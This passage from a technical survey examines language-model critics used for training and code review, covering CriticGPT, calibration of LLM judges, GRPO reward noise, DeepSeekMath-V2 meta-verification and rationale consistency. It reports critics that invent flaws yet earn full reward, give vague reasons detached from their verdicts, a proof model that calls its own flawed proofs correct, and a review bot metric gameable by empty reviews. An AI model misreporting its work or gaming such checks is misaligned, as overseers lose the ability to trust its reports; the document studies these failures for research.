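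Two features of the design complicate that conclusion. A discriminator might recognise a careless annotator's writing style and mark the summary down without finding any particular flaw. This would widen the gap, although there would be no hidden criticism to put into words. Critique also gets some outside help that discrimination does not, because the person who judges the critiques filters out invalid ones. A model could propose a doubtful flaw and leave the person to check whether it is real, which could make the gap negative.

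Later work on CriticGPT cast doubt on using a discriminator to measure what a model knows. McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The critics were thus naming flaws that the discriminator had missed, the opposite of the failure that Saunders and colleagues had worried about. This comparison is looser than Saunders and colleagues' comparison because the discriminators and critics were separate models with different training. McAleese and colleagues concluded only tentatively that training a discriminator is not enough to extract what a model knows, and they left the gap between discrimination and critique for future study.

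## How accurate and calibrated a critic must be for each use

Every critic described so far misses some flaws and reports others that do not exist. How much these errors matter depends on how the critiques are used. A penalty's effect on the policy is averaged over many thousands of answers, while a person reads one critique of one answer and has to decide whether to believe it.

### One critic at different base rates

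Suppose, as an illustration, that a critic flags 90% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, and that each flag gives the policy a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is 0.9 for a flawed output and 0.1 for a sound one. This gap of 0.8 doesn't depend on the base rate (the share of outputs that are flawed), so the training signal favors sound outputs whether half the outputs are flawed or one in a hundred.

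The share of complaints that are true does depend on the base rate $b$:

$$\frac{0.9\,b}{0.9\,b+0.1\,(1-b)}$$

For 1,000 outputs, this gives:

| Flawed outputs | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | True share of complaints | Flawed share of unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 10% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% | 0.1% |

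The policy moves down this table as training improves it. The critic stays the same, but its complaints go from mostly true to mostly false, which makes it a worse explainer. Its silence becomes more reliable, mainly because there are fewer flaws to miss. The fourth column also overstates how many complaints are true, because it counts any complaint about a flawed output as true. The style critique of the path function would count, even though it missed the security hole.

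The critic's flag rate is also a misleading estimate of the failure rate. When 5% of outputs are flawed, the critic flags 14%, almost three times as many. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) addresses this bias by having people label a sample that the judge has also labelled, which gives estimates of both of the judge's error rates. Here the corrected failure rate is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%. This corrects the overall rate but cannot identify which complaints are false.

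All of this assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can control. The critic must have a 90% chance of flagging a flawed output, whatever the output's length, tone or kind of flaw. If it caught every kind of bug except faulty path checks, its average could still be 90%, but training would not teach the policy to fix them, and a policy can learn to exploit such gaps. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption. It treats each wrong verdict as a random flip, estimates one pair of flip rates for the whole dataset, and leaves rates that vary with difficulty to future work.

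### False alarms slow training down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors of this kind do to GRPO when the reward is simply pass or fail. Their central quantity is $J$, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of incorrect answers that pass. For the critic above, $J$ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as the penalty gap. The average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of an incorrect one by

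$$\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}$$

where $p$ is the share of incorrect answers and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, the policy improves. If it is negative, the policy gets worse. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. They conclude that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, as long as $J$ stays positive.

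The rate still matters. In their simplest model, the share of incorrect answers changes at the speed

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Putting the example critic into this formula shows that it trains the policy 80% as fast as a perfect critic would when half the answers are flawed, 50% as fast at a base rate of 5%, and 26% as fast at 1%. By then, false alarms cause most of the variation in the rewards. The rule of thumb in the paper, that a $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, therefore understates the cost late in training. The paper's long-run analysis supports this. With a perfect critic the flawed share eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, but if the critic sometimes fails correct answers, it falls only in proportion to $1/t$.

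Small groups add further noise. With 5% of answers flawed, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no flawed answer. The critic still raises at least one false alarm in 57% of those groups, and each time GRPO makes a sound answer less likely. These mistakes cancel out over many groups only if the false alarms are random.

### Scores that are wrong in level

A critic is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives a 0.8 chance of being correct are correct. GRPO doesn't need calibration because it subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. A critic could therefore rate every answer far too highly without changing the policy update. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 (mean 0.4, standard deviation 0.163) and scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.082)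 both give advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22.

More generally, multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged, but uneven distortions change them. Scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 keep the answers in the same order but give advantages of −1.02, −0.34 and +1.36, so the middle answer now becomes less likely.

This invariance complicates one proposed remedy for noisy verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports GRPO runs in which 10% of wrong answers passed and 20% of right answers failed. One correction, which subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides the result by 0.7, brought the average score on six mathematics benchmarks close to the score from training on clean rewards. Standardising would cancel this correction completely if the algorithm first applied it to every reward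 in a group, so the benefit must depend on applying it elsewhere in the calculation.

Calibration begins to matter when developers compare a score with something outside its group, most simply a fixed threshold. If scores of at least 0.5 get a reward of 1 and lower scores get 0, the first group's rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The second group's rewards are all 1, so it gives no training signal.

In a second case, developers add the critic's score to another reward. Suppose the lowest-scoring answer in each group also earns 0.3 for brevity. In the first group, this raises its total from 0.2 to 0.5, still below the best answer's 0.6. In the second group, it raises the total from 0.7 to 1.0, above the best answer's 0.9. A constant error in the critic's scores would still cancel, but an error in their spread would change how much the critic counts relative to the other reward.

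The level of the scores also matters when an algorithm compares answers across prompts. If the two groups belong to different prompts and the algorithm measures all six scores against their common mean of 0.6, even the worst answer to the second prompt gets a positive advantage, and the best answer to the first gets none. The same problem occurs when developers use the highest-scoring outputs from a whole dataset for further training. If the critic scores poetry more generously than code, they will select too much poetry.

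### How well calibrated LLM judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. They measured expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into bins by stated confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins. When the models stated their own confidence, the results included these:

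| Judge | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 12.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 |

Most of the models were overconfident, and GPT-4o's verdicts clustered at 90% to 100% confidence with much lower accuracy. Asking GPT-4o the same question ten times and counting the votes raised the error to 47.1, and using the probability of the answer token gave 45.1. The more accurate judges in the table were also better calibrated, but even the best were off by almost 12 points. The figures for the weakest judges need some caution, because guessing between two answers should give about 50% accuracy. A score of 20% suggests that the scoring also counted something other than a wrong choice, such as an inconsistent verdict. All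 the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a judge's calibration carries over between kinds of task. Their judges gave a probability that an answer was correct, on tasks from school mathematics to summarisation. The eight main judges, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters, had an average Brier score of 0.414. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so lower is better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Their probabilities were therefore worse than useless if taken literally, but they still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 61% of the time, which is some signal that GRPO could use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, had a better Brier score of 0.232.

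A common repair is to fit a curve to some labelled examples that converts the judge's scores into better probabilities. For the eight main judges, a curve fitted on one task by Platt scaling made the probabilities worse on another task in 34% of cases. A simpler one-parameter adjustment, fitted with 16 labels from the new task, made them worse in only 9%. Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled examples alone cannot guarantee a repair. If a judge gives every answer on a new task the same score, the answers might be right 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and there is no way to tell which without labels. A policy in training keeps changing the answers that its critic sees, so developers who rely on a threshold would presumably need fresh labels as training goes on.

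Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions either. When Afrin and Shihab accepted answers scoring at least 0.5, Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728. The study used only 40 questions per task, with answers from two very small models. The judges gave only a number, so the results don't show whether writing a critique first would improve calibration.

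### What a reader needs instead

A reader cannot average over thousands of critiques, so each individual claim has to be worth the time it takes to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, turned this into a formula for a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. The reviewer should report the findings that maximise

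$$q\,S-V-(1-q)\,F$$

where $q$ is the probability that the finding is right, $S$ is what a correct finding saves, $V$ is the cost of having a person check it, and $F$ is the harm a false alarm does.

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a complaint takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. At the 32% precision of the earlier example, each complaint saves the reader about six minutes on average. At 8%, it wastes almost ten. The break-even precision is 23%, which this critic reaches when about 3% of outputs are flawed. If the policy produces flawed outputs less often than that, showing people all of the complaints wastes more time than it saves, although the same complaints still push training in the right direction.

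Such a critic can still be useful to a reader if it expresses doubt accurately. When 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, it makes 140 complaints, of which 45 are true. Suppose it calls 40 of the complaints near-certain and 36 of those are true, while only nine of the other 100 are true. A reader can then check only the 40 near-certain complaints and gain more than 43 minutes from each on average. If the critic sounds equally certain about all 140, the reader can't tell which ones to check, although this overconfidence would not affect GRPO.

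Severity matters for the same reason. A true complaint has negative value if the benefit of fixing the problem is smaller than the effort of reading about it. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. The style critique of the path function misjudges severity by giving a missing docstring the same 3 out of 10 as a security hole.

A system could also use a judge's uncertainty to decide which cases to settle automatically and which to send to a human reviewer. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes estimating this uncertainty with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probe's estimate does not appear in the critique, so developers would have to show it to the reader separately.

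### CriticGPT and the price of catching more bugs

The trade-off between missing flaws and inventing them was already central to CriticGPT in 2024. To train the critic, McAleese and colleagues needed code with known flaws, because contractors could struggle to verify obscure claims about ordinary code. So they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors were also supposed to check that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

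Next, the contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. They rated whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used PPO to train the critic to score well on it. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated evaluations. The researchers suspect that raters agreed less often without a known bug to refer to, which made the reward model less reliable.

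On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The result for naturally occurring bugs is less clear. The paper's abstract reports that model-written critiques were preferred to human ones 63% of the time, but OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, gives 63% as the rate at which CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's.

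Another experiment shows the effect of a low base rate. CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without critiques, only 6% got similarly low ratings. This roughly fourfold increase in confirmed problems made the critic useful for finding bad training data. It was less useful for explaining what was wrong with a particular answer, because reviewers did not agree that there was a substantial problem in about three of every four flagged answers. Most of these answers were not code, so they were outside the critic's training.

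McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance with a search procedure. It makes the critic quote a passage of the code and comment on it, keeps the most promising attempts, and then makes the critic quote another passage. After several rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it selects the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of quoted passages}$$

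A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented bugs and nitpicks. Without this search, the trained critic could be less thorough than ChatGPT on natural bugs, because training had made it more cautious.

Pairing contractors with CriticGPT gave a better balance than any setting of $\lambda$ that McAleese and colleagues tried with the model alone. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's own critiques. McAleese and colleagues said they did not know which balance was best for training. Finding out would have meant collecting ratings and training a policy for each setting, which was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better policies, but noted that a critic could replace varied human mistakes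 in the labels with consistent ones, which could make the trained policy worse.

### Separate settings for training and review

Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, and her colleagues favored precision in the later Codex reviewer. They accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. Giving the reviewer access to the code repository and letting it run code reduced both missed bugs and false alarms. Users can also adjust the balance by telling the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, as much as possible, or something in between.

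For training, Trębacz and colleagues recommend automated checks that catch as many of a policy's mistakes as possible, even if that makes them over-sensitive. These checks can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. They argue that using one verifier for both training and deployment risks failing at both.

The arithmetic only partly supports this advice. The table below compares the earlier critic with two hypothetical ones. Its last two columns use Rad and colleagues' formula for the average advantage of sound answers over flawed ones.

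| Critic | Flags flawed / sound outputs | Penalty gap | True complaints at 5% flawed | GRPO gap at 50% flawed | GRPO gap at 5% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 98% / 30% | 0.68 | 15% | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Middle | 90% / 10% | 0.80 | 32% | 1.60 | 2.31 |
| Cautious | 50% / 1% | 0.49 | 72% | 1.12 | 2.68 |

With a plain penalty, the sensitive critic separates good from bad answers better than the cautious one, even though 85% of its complaints are false when 5% of answers are flawed. Under GRPO, the sensitive critic is still better when half the answers are flawed, but the cautious one is better when flaws are rare, because the sensitive critic's many false alarms inflate the standard deviation. This reversal assumes large groups. In about three quarters of groups of eight, the cautious critic raises no complaint, and the lost signal cancels its advantage. Over-sensitivity is therefore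 more tolerable in training than in review, but it still has drawbacks, and the best setting may change as the policy improves.

Evidence from use is encouraging but indirect. According to Trębacz and colleagues, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code that Codex itself had written and 53% for code by people. These rates don't directly measure accuracy, because programmers may act on a wrong comment or ignore a correct but unimportant one. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from OpenHands, a company that makes coding agents, similarly measures the precision of the company's review bot as the share of its suggestions that programmers adopt. It also counts a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so the bot could raise its score by returning more reviews without suggestions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams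 may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Poor critiques as input to a reward model

False claims in a critique can harm training when a reward model takes the critique as input, but not when the pipeline discards the text and keeps only a good enough verdict. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had six language models write critiques of the answers in 5,000 human preference pairs. They trained reward models on the answers with the critiques attached, and tested these reward models on new pairs with critiques from the same source.

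With a small base model, LLaMA2-7B, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 16 percentage points. Critiques by the much weaker LLaMA2-7B-Chat lowered accuracy from 60% to 39% on safety questions and from 55% to 43% on reasoning. They raised accuracy on ordinary chat, but from a starting point of only 20%, far below chance. The same weak critiques did less harm to a larger base model with 35 billion parameters, and slightly raised its reasoning accuracy, from 72% to 74%.

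Good critiques did not always help either. Ye and colleagues also started from Command R, a model already trained on a large amount of preference data. When they added GPT-4 Turbo's critiques, its accuracy fell from 90% to 87% on reasoning and from 63% to 51% on PandaLM, a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, although it improved on deliberately tricky chat questions. They estimate that one good critique can be worth about 40 ordinary preference pairs, but this applies to weak starting models with little data. They did not train a policy with any of these reward models, so the effect on the policy is unknown.

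### Statistical tests for complaints

One way to protect readers from false claims is to have a second model check each complaint, an approach known as meta-verification. Li, Vajipey and colleagues (2024), in *CriticAL*, used statistical tests instead. Their critic looks for faults in scientific models of data, such as a model that predicts radon levels in houses. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads descriptions of the dataset and the scientific model, and writes Python functions that each compute one number, for example the difference in variability between basements and first floors.
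2. The program computes this number for the real data and for many datasets simulated from the scientific model.
3. The share of simulated datasets with a value at least as large as the real one gives a p-value. A very small share means that the real data would be surprising if the scientific model were right.
4. The program keeps only the discrepancies whose p-values fall below a threshold, after a correction for the number of tests.

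The Bonferroni correction that Li and colleagues use is essential because the critic proposes 24 tests at a time. If the tests were independent and the scientific model had no fault, a threshold of 5% would produce at least one false complaint about 71% of the time. The correction is equivalent to lowering each test's threshold to 5% divided by 24, or about 0.2%.

In one demonstration, Li and colleagues left the floor of the house out of a radon model and added irrelevant columns to the data. Of twenty proposed critiques, five passed the tests. Four correctly identified the missing floor variable, and the fifth described a real mismatch in the range of values but did not identify its cause. An ordinary LLM critic recommended generic extensions, and revisions based on its advice often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones. In larger simulations with known faults, the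 rate of false complaints closely followed the chosen threshold.

Readers need that control over false alarms as flaws become rare. If 1% of scientific models have a flaw and the critic catches 90% of them, then 48% of its complaints are true at a false alarm rate of 1%, and 90% are true at a rate of 0.1%. A stricter threshold would normally also miss more real flaws, so the actual gain would be smaller.

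The method requires a way to simulate data under the assumption that nothing is wrong. Li and colleagues tested it only on Bayesian statistical models, which can simulate such data, and there is no obvious equivalent for an essay or the path function. The tests also cover only the numbers. A language model writes the prose critique afterwards from the Python function and its p-value, and it can still misinterpret a statistically sound result.

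## Critics trained only to give the right score

What a critic is rewarded for in training partly determines how often its complaints are true. Correct verdicts are easy to obtain, because preference datasets already contain them and an expert can score a proof without explaining the score. Checking reasons takes longer, so developers often reward a critic only for its verdict. In this outcome-only training, nothing the critic writes before the verdict affects its reward, and its reasons can get worse even as its verdicts improve.

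### A full reward for an invented error

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to grade mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The verifier summarises any issues it finds in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error or critical gap. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs to provide the correct answers. At first, the reward was

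$$R_{format}\cdot R_{score},\qquad R_{score}=1-|s'-s|$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ is the expert's. The format term is 1 if the output contains a summary and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. Neither term depends on what the summary says.

Take a short proof that the sum of two odd numbers is always even: "Let the numbers be 2k+1 and 2k+1. Their sum is 4k+2, which is even." The proof uses the same k twice, so it covers only the case where the two numbers are equal, and we can suppose that an expert gives it 0. Here are four invented analyses of this proof, with the advantages they would get as one GRPO group:

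| Analysis | Score | Score reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both numbers use k, so the proof covers only equal numbers." | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| "4k+2 is odd whenever k is odd." | 0 | 1 | +0.90 |
| "Both numbers use k, so the proof covers only equal numbers." | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| "The proof is complete." | 1 | 0 | −1.51 |

The second objection is false, since 4k+2 is even for every whole number k, but training reinforces it as much as the true one. The third analysis explains the flaw perfectly, but training makes it less likely because it misjudges how serious the flaw is. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, because a verifier can get the full reward on flawed proofs even if it invents the flaws it reports.

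A critique's text can contradict its verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a problem whose answer is 48. A verifier with no special training correctly rejected the answer 54, but its feedback recalculated 54 and called the answer "actually correct". Outcome-only training would fully reward that output, even though a student who read the feedback would keep the wrong answer.

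### Multiplying by a second check

To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give similar ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether each alleged defect exists and whether the analysis describes it accurately. An analysis gets 0 if all its alleged defects are wrong and 0.5 if only some are. If they are all right, or if the analysis alleges none, the meta-verifier goes on to check the wording and whether the score fits the defects. It then gives 1, or 0.5 if it finds a problem. The verifier's reward becomes

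$$R_V=R_{format}\cdot R_{score}\cdot R_{meta}$$

Applying these rules to the four analyses gives:

| Analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's score | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaw, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1.68 |
| Invented error, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Real flaw, score 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| No flaw, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.76 |

The critique with the invented error now scores as badly as one that misses the flaw. Comparing the score with the defects also helps catch penalties that the critique does not justify. If a verifier gave a proof 0 and cited only a misspelt word, the criticism would be true, but the meta-verifier should still deduct half a point because a spelling mistake does not merit a 0. The style critique of the path function would fail the same test.

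The meta-verifier does not check whether an analysis is complete. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that alleges no defects, even if the proof has obvious errors, and an analysis that names only one of two fatal gaps can still get full marks. Only the score reward discourages omissions. This suits a reader who wants every complaint to be worth checking, but it leaves any praise in the analysis untested.

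With meta-verification, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same, so score accuracy did not reveal the difference in the quality of the reasons. However, the meta-verifier that measured the improvement had also supplied part of the reward, so the verifier may partly have learned what that model accepts. Shao and colleagues do not report expert ratings of the analyses before and after the change.

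The average also doesn't show how much the complaints themselves improved, because an analysis with no complaints can easily get a 1. Suppose 40% of the analyses made no complaints and all of them got a 1. The average score of the remaining analyses would then have risen from 0.75 to 0.93.

Shao and colleagues later used the same checks to label new proofs. They generated many analyses of each proof, had the meta-verifier check every reported issue several times, and gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported. These labels replaced human annotation in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, which is better evidence than the 0.96 because it involves experts, but they give no agreement rate.

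They also used meta-verification to make the proof-writing model criticise its own work. When that model had to assess its own proof in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found errors. Its reward was therefore changed to

$$R=R_{format}\,(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z),\qquad R_Z=R_{score}\cdot R_{meta}$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof and $R_Z$ is the reward for the self-assessment. If the proof is worth 0, admitting the fatal gap earns 0.24 and claiming success earns nothing. If the proof is worth 0.5, an accurate self-assessment brings the total to 0.62, and a false claim of perfection brings it to 0.50. The model earns the full reward of 1 only if it writes a correct proof and recognises it as correct.

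### Experts' reasons as a checklist

The meta-verifier works on proofs, where an objection is usually either right or wrong. But critics also compare advertisements, stories and advice, where a true objection may be irrelevant. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures rationale consistency, the share of human experts' reasons that also appear among the critic's. Wang and Liu's team, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, is different from the one that built Text2Grad.

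The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explain their preferences, with 250 each from code, general conversation, science and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the explanations into reasons that each made one specific point, and discarded vague remarks. The researchers kept cases with three to seven reasons. A critic had to list its reasons in order of importance before giving a verdict. A second language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well each of the critic's reasons matched each human reason.

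One human reason can match at most one of the critic's reasons, and vice versa. Without this rule, a broad remark such as "B follows the instructions better" could get credit for several human reasons at once. If $S_k$ is the highest total that such a matching can reach in case $k$, and $|R_h^{(k)}|$ is the number of human reasons, then

$$\text{rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_h^{(k)}|}$$

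In one case, two critics reached the same verdict for very different reasons. A user asked for advertisements for "Tips" with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress, and set a limit of 100. Experts preferred answer B and gave four reasons. Answer A left out the name "Tips", used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but its critique cited the heading "Under 100 Characters", the emoji and the clear labels as strengths, and matched none of the four reasons. The critique from the larger o3 matched three, identifying that A was too long and lacked the name and that B had dropped "in advance".

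Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Accuracy and rationale consistency generally rose together, but o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's at similar accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash's was also well below Gemini 3 Pro's. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on consistency.

The measure seems stable. When DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a Qwen model, the scores hardly changed ($R^2$ = 0.983). On 207 creative-writing cases with different annotators, the models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85).

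Rationale consistency counts the human reasons that a critic finds but ignores any false ones it adds, so a critique that matches all four human reasons and invents a fifth flaw would still score 1. The study also has no human baseline. Experts may notice different things in the same pair of answers, so we can't tell how far 0.4 falls below what one expert would score against another's list.

### Level rewards, declining reasons

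Wang and colleagues then used GRPO to train critics in two ways. One group got a reward of 1 for matching the human preference and 0 otherwise. The other got a combined reward for the verdict and the reasons. Training used one Qwen model to match the reasons, and DeepSeek-R1 did the matching for these results:

| Critic | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing | Reasons with one-sided praise |
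|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2505 | 0.2385 | 17.76% |
| Outcome-only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 | 61.97% |
| Combined reward | 0.3718 | 0.2526 | 0.05% |

The outcome reward curve was almost the same in both kinds of training, so a developer watching only that curve would have seen no difference. But outcome-only training reduced rationale consistency by about 16% on HelpSteer3 and 30% on creative writing, relative to the starting model. The paper reports no confidence intervals for these figures.

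Outcome-only training also changed the kinds of reasons given. Before training, most included specific evidence, such as the location of an error. After it, more were claims like "the code has a logical error", with no location, or general remarks like "Response B is more detailed". Remarks that praised one answer without comparing it with the other more than tripled. Reasons based only on style became more common, as did reasons that nobody could check against the answers.

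Wang and colleagues suggest that the model stopped checking carefully and relied on easier cues because careful checking had little connection with the reward. Another possible cause is that specific claims are risky. A critic that counts characters may count wrongly and reach the wrong verdict as a result, while "B is more detailed" is compatible with whichever response the critic was already likely to choose. Since GRPO gives every token in a critique the same advantage, it reinforces vague praise that accompanies a right verdict as much as it reinforces a careful check. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

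### The combined reward

For the critic's list, Wang and colleagues use average precision, a measure from search engines that favours relevant items near the top:

$$R_{rationale}=\frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_{k}P@k\cdot I(k)$$

Here $I(k)$ is 1 if the critic's $k$-th reason matches a human one, and $P@k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. If experts give four reasons and the critic's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. Two vague remarks at the top of the list would push the matches down to third and fifth place and lower the reward to 0.18. The final reward is

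$$R_{final}=R_{rationale}\cdot R_{outcome}$$

so a right verdict with no matching reason earns nothing, and neither does a good list with a wrong verdict.

The combined reward also made the verdicts more accurate. On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two benchmarks of difficult comparisons, the 14-billion-parameter critic averaged 82.9% accuracy with the combined reward and 76.8% with outcome-only training. The 30-billion-parameter critic averaged 84.6% and 80.3%, respectively. Outcome-only training evidently taught the critics habits that worked on the training pairs but less well on new ones.

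Wang and colleagues also trained a policy with each kind of critic as the reward model and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2, a later version of the ArenaHard benchmark. On creative writing, the policy trained with the combined-reward critic scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the outcome-only critic scored 62.0%. They attribute the gain to implicit constraints in writing prompts, such as required elements or word limits, which the policy can ignore if the critic doesn't check them. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

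The gain in rationale consistency was much smaller outside the training data. On creative writing, the combined reward raised consistency by only 0.014 over the starting model, so its main effect there was to prevent the decline. One-sided praise nearly disappeared because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors when it prepared the human checklists. A sentence of pure praise was unlikely to match any item, so the critic learned to write complaints. Complaints are usually more helpful to a reader, but the change doesn't show that the critic's verdict depends on them.

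### Agreement with experts and faithfulness

Rationale consistency measures whether a critic's reasons agree with those of experts, not whether those reasons produced its verdict. In the advertising example, o3-mini may really have chosen B because of its emoji and heading. If so, its critique faithfully explained a poor decision but still scored zero for rationale consistency. Another critic could choose the longer answer every time, list the flaws that experts tend to mention, and score highly with an unfaithful critique.

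Wang and colleagues interpret the rise in one-sided praise as a sign that the critic often picks the winner first and then praises it. This is plausible, but the wording of a critique cannot show when the model reached its verdict. To test this, they would have to edit the reasons and see whether the verdict changed.

One of the paper's results suggests that the connection between a critic's reasons and its verdict can be weak. Rewarding only the reasons made the critic's verdicts inconsistent with its reasoning, even though it wrote the reasons first. The combined reward stopped this, but it rewards a good list of reasons and a correct verdict for appearing together, and a critic could learn to produce each separately. The paper says its method requires the reasons to necessitate the verdict, but the formula contains no such requirement. In the advertising example, one of the experts' four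 reasons counts against the winner, so a critic still has to weigh the reasons to reach a verdict.

The paper's use of "deceptive alignment" can also mislead. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to preserve a different goal, but Wang and colleagues use it for a critic that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. They did not test whether any critic had a hidden goal or intended to deceive, and habits learned from an incomplete reward are enough to explain their results.

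*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) studies reasoning models trained on whether their final answers are correct. It measures more directly how much the written reasoning affects the answer, and also whether a reader can verify the answer from it. Both properties improved reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Adding them to the reward improved both without reducing accuracy. The paper doesn't test critics. A critic that starts out fairly accurate has no room for a 50-point gain, so if the pattern carries over, outcome-only training would be unlikely to make its written reasons affect its score more.

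*Judging the Justification* (2026) introduces DeCert, a method that also checks whether a critic's reasons are consistent with its verdict, without needing human explanations. DeCert samples several judgments of the same pair of answers, assesses whether the reasons in each are valid and support the verdict, and trains the critic to prefer the better-justified judgments, even among those that share the same correct verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 14.8 points on a measure that requires the critic to make the same choice whichever answer comes first. A critic trained this way should contradict itself less, but the reasons it gives may still not be what caused its verdict.

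### Lucky guesses between two answers

A critic that guesses which of two answers is better will be right about half the time. If it can judge 60% of pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be guesses with made-up reasons. A model solving a mathematics problem with a numerical answer is far less likely to guess correctly.

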